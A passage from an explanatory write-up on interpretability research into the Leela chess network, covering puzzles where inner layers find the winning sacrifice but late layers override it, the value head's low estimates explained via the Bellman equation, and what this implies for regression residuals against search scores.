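### Solutions that the last layers override

Sandmann and colleagues show that misses like this one form a pattern. They took the network from Jenner's study and fed each layer's activations into the policy head, skipping the later layers, to find the move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. Playing strength rises unevenly, from 993 Elo after layer 5 to 1117 after layer 11, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 at the output.

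The researchers call the 8,648 puzzles mentioned earlier, in which an inner layer ranks the correct move first but the output does not, "forgotten puzzles". They selected these from the Lichess database with filters similar to Jenner's. They also required the full network to find each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. For comparison, 23,601 puzzles passed the same kind of filters and had the correct move ranked first at the output.

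The look-ahead found by Jenner and colleagues is also present in the forgotten puzzles. The third-ply square has an unusually large effect in the middle layers, and a probe can predict the third-ply move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move loses first place only in the last half of the last layer.

In this set, 87.3% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, 76.9% of the correct moves are checks and 77.9% are captures. Almost half of the solutions end in mate, about half of those in two moves. In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network plays a quiet move instead of the correct move.

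Sandmann and colleagues attribute the override to a learned preference for safe play. They used Stockfish 8's evaluation terms to measure which kinds of moves each layer favours, and found that late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. They then added a fixed vector to the activations in layer 13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. This raised the share of 10,000 general puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, and recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles.

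This is good evidence that caution contributes to the misses, but weaker evidence that the change only removes an override. With the change, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions are often aggressive, so a push towards aggressive moves will help with puzzles in general.

### The value head one ply earlier

The value head's results bear most directly on the residual. The comparison described earlier, in which the value head nearly always rated the correct move above the policy head's choice, begins one move into the puzzle. The regressions use the value of the original position, and there the picture is very different:

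| Puzzles | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score | Win after the correct move |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 0.43 | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 0.74 | 88.6% |

In the forgotten puzzles, the side to move has a winning line, but the value head assigns a higher probability to a loss than to a win. One ply later, the average win probability it assigns is 54 percentage points higher.

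Sandmann and colleagues explain the low values with the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a position to the values of the positions that can follow it. If a player chooses move m with probability π(m), then

V(s) = Σₘ π(m) × V(s after m),

with all values from that player's point of view. The researchers used the policy head's probabilities for π(m) and the value head for the positions after each move. For the forgotten puzzles, the sum gives a win probability of 23.0%, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%.

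The correct move has an average probability of 16.9% and leads to a win probability of about 76%, so it contributes 12.8 of the 23.0 percentage points. Most of the remaining probability goes to moves that lead to a draw or a loss. The value head's estimate matches the win probability of a player who usually misses the correct move.

This match doesn't mean that the value head learned from such players, since both sides searched in its training games. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move got the most visits in 99.4% of them. In the earlier model, this means p is close to 1, so the problem must be r, the network's ability to tell these positions apart from similar ones.

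The researchers think these exact positions probably never occurred in training, so the network has to generalise from others. Suppose a bishop sacrifice is possible in 100 positions that look alike to the network. It wins in 10 of them, and the other 90 are worth 0.45 each. Players who search make the sacrifice in the 10 positions where it wins and, by mistake, in one where it loses. The average result is then 0.50 over all 100 positions, but 0.91 over the 11 that follow a sacrifice. A network that learned only these averages would value a winning position at 0.50 before the sacrifice and 0.91 immediately after it. The move is evidence of a win because strong players seldom sacrifice without a good reason.

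The policy and value heads read the same final activations, which probably explains why they tend to fail together. Miłosz and colleagues found something similar in BT4 when they looked at positions where the network chose a wrong move but learned the right one after further training. Before that training, the median difference between its win and loss probabilities was only 0.02. In five of the six such positions they examined in detail, the value head already rated the position after the winning move above the one after the move played.

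These results also show why consistency between successive values is a weak test of tactical knowledge. In the forgotten puzzles, the direct values give an expected score of 0.43, and averaging over the next moves gives 0.41. The value head therefore passes the test, even though its values don't reflect the win. Choosing the best next move, as a search does, reveals the win. Leela's engine found the correct move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles with a limit of 8 nodes, 92.0% with 128 and 99.1% with 2,048.

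### What this predicts for the residual

We can use the value-head figures to predict the regression results. Nobody has published handcrafted scores for these puzzles, so suppose that in both groups the static score is 0.45 and the deep search score is 0.95, which makes the search correction 0.5. In the solved puzzles, the network's value would be 0.29 above the static score, reflecting 58% of the correction. In the forgotten puzzles, it would be 0.02 below the static score, reflecting none of the correction.

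If an analyst pooled the two groups and fitted a single slope to the correction, the slope would be about 0.41 and the predicted value would be 0.65 for every puzzle. The residual would be +0.08 for the solved puzzles and −0.23 for the forgotten ones. Sacrifices are far more common in the forgotten group, so residuals from a regression on deep search should tend to be negative for the side with a winning sacrifice.

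Deeper search could even make the fit worse in such positions. In this example, the static score differs from the network's value by 0.02 in the forgotten puzzles, while the deep score differs by 0.52. A quiescence search limited to captures would often stay close to the static score. Search should therefore shrink the residual only slightly in sacrifices, and the curve may turn downwards once the search is deep enough to find the sacrifices.

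An analyst can test this explanation by running the network on the position after the first move of the search's main line and converting the value back to the original player's point of view. If the value jumps towards the deep search score, the network detects the tactic only after that move is played. If it stays low, the network may not detect the tactic at all, or the search may be wrong.

The difference between sacrifices and other tactics is probably smaller than this example suggests. Sandmann and colleagues sorted the puzzles by whether the policy head succeeded, which also tends to separate high values from low ones. An analyst should identify sacrifices from the engine's main line, without looking at the network's output.

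### From move probabilities to the variance of values

Most of this evidence concerns the policy output. All four studies measured the effects of their interventions on move probabilities. Sandmann and colleagues also recorded the value head's output but did not intervene on it. Jenner and colleagues point out that the mechanisms they found are in the part of the network that the policy and value heads share, so the value head could use them too.

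The value head might use information about later moves differently from the policy head. The policy head can use this information only if it has been moved to the squares of the first move. The value head combines information from all 64 squares, so it could use the third-ply square directly, without the transfer in layer 12. Repeating the patching experiments and recording the change in v would show whether v depends on that square. Applying the value head to earlier layers would show whether the low values in forgotten puzzles come from the same late override that changes the moves.

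The positions are also highly selected. Jenner and colleagues kept about 2.5% of their puzzles, and puzzles are themselves unusual positions. The studies cover few networks. The interventions by Jenner, Cruz and Sandmann all used versions of one 15-layer network, and Lin and colleagues used BT4, although Sandmann and colleagues did find forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks.

Look-ahead could therefore be real and still explain little of the residual. If it raises v by 0.3 in 2% of ordinary positions and has no effect in the rest, it adds 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.3², or about 0.0018, to the variance of v. That is about 9% of the static residual if the residual has variance 0.02. If the same effect occurred in 10% of positions, the share would be about 40%. None of these studies measured how often look-ahead affects the value in ordinary games.

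An analyst could estimate the share by taking random positions from games, getting the main line from an engine, and blocking the flow of information out of the third-ply square in the relevant heads. The variance of the resulting changes in v, compared with the changes from blocking a random square, would roughly measure how much this mechanism contributes. This estimate would probably be too low, because the information can take other routes. Sandmann and colleagues cut the entry in layer 12 in forgotten puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first in the second-to-last layer. The correct move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, and in 44.4% when they also cut the corresponding entry in a head in layer 13.
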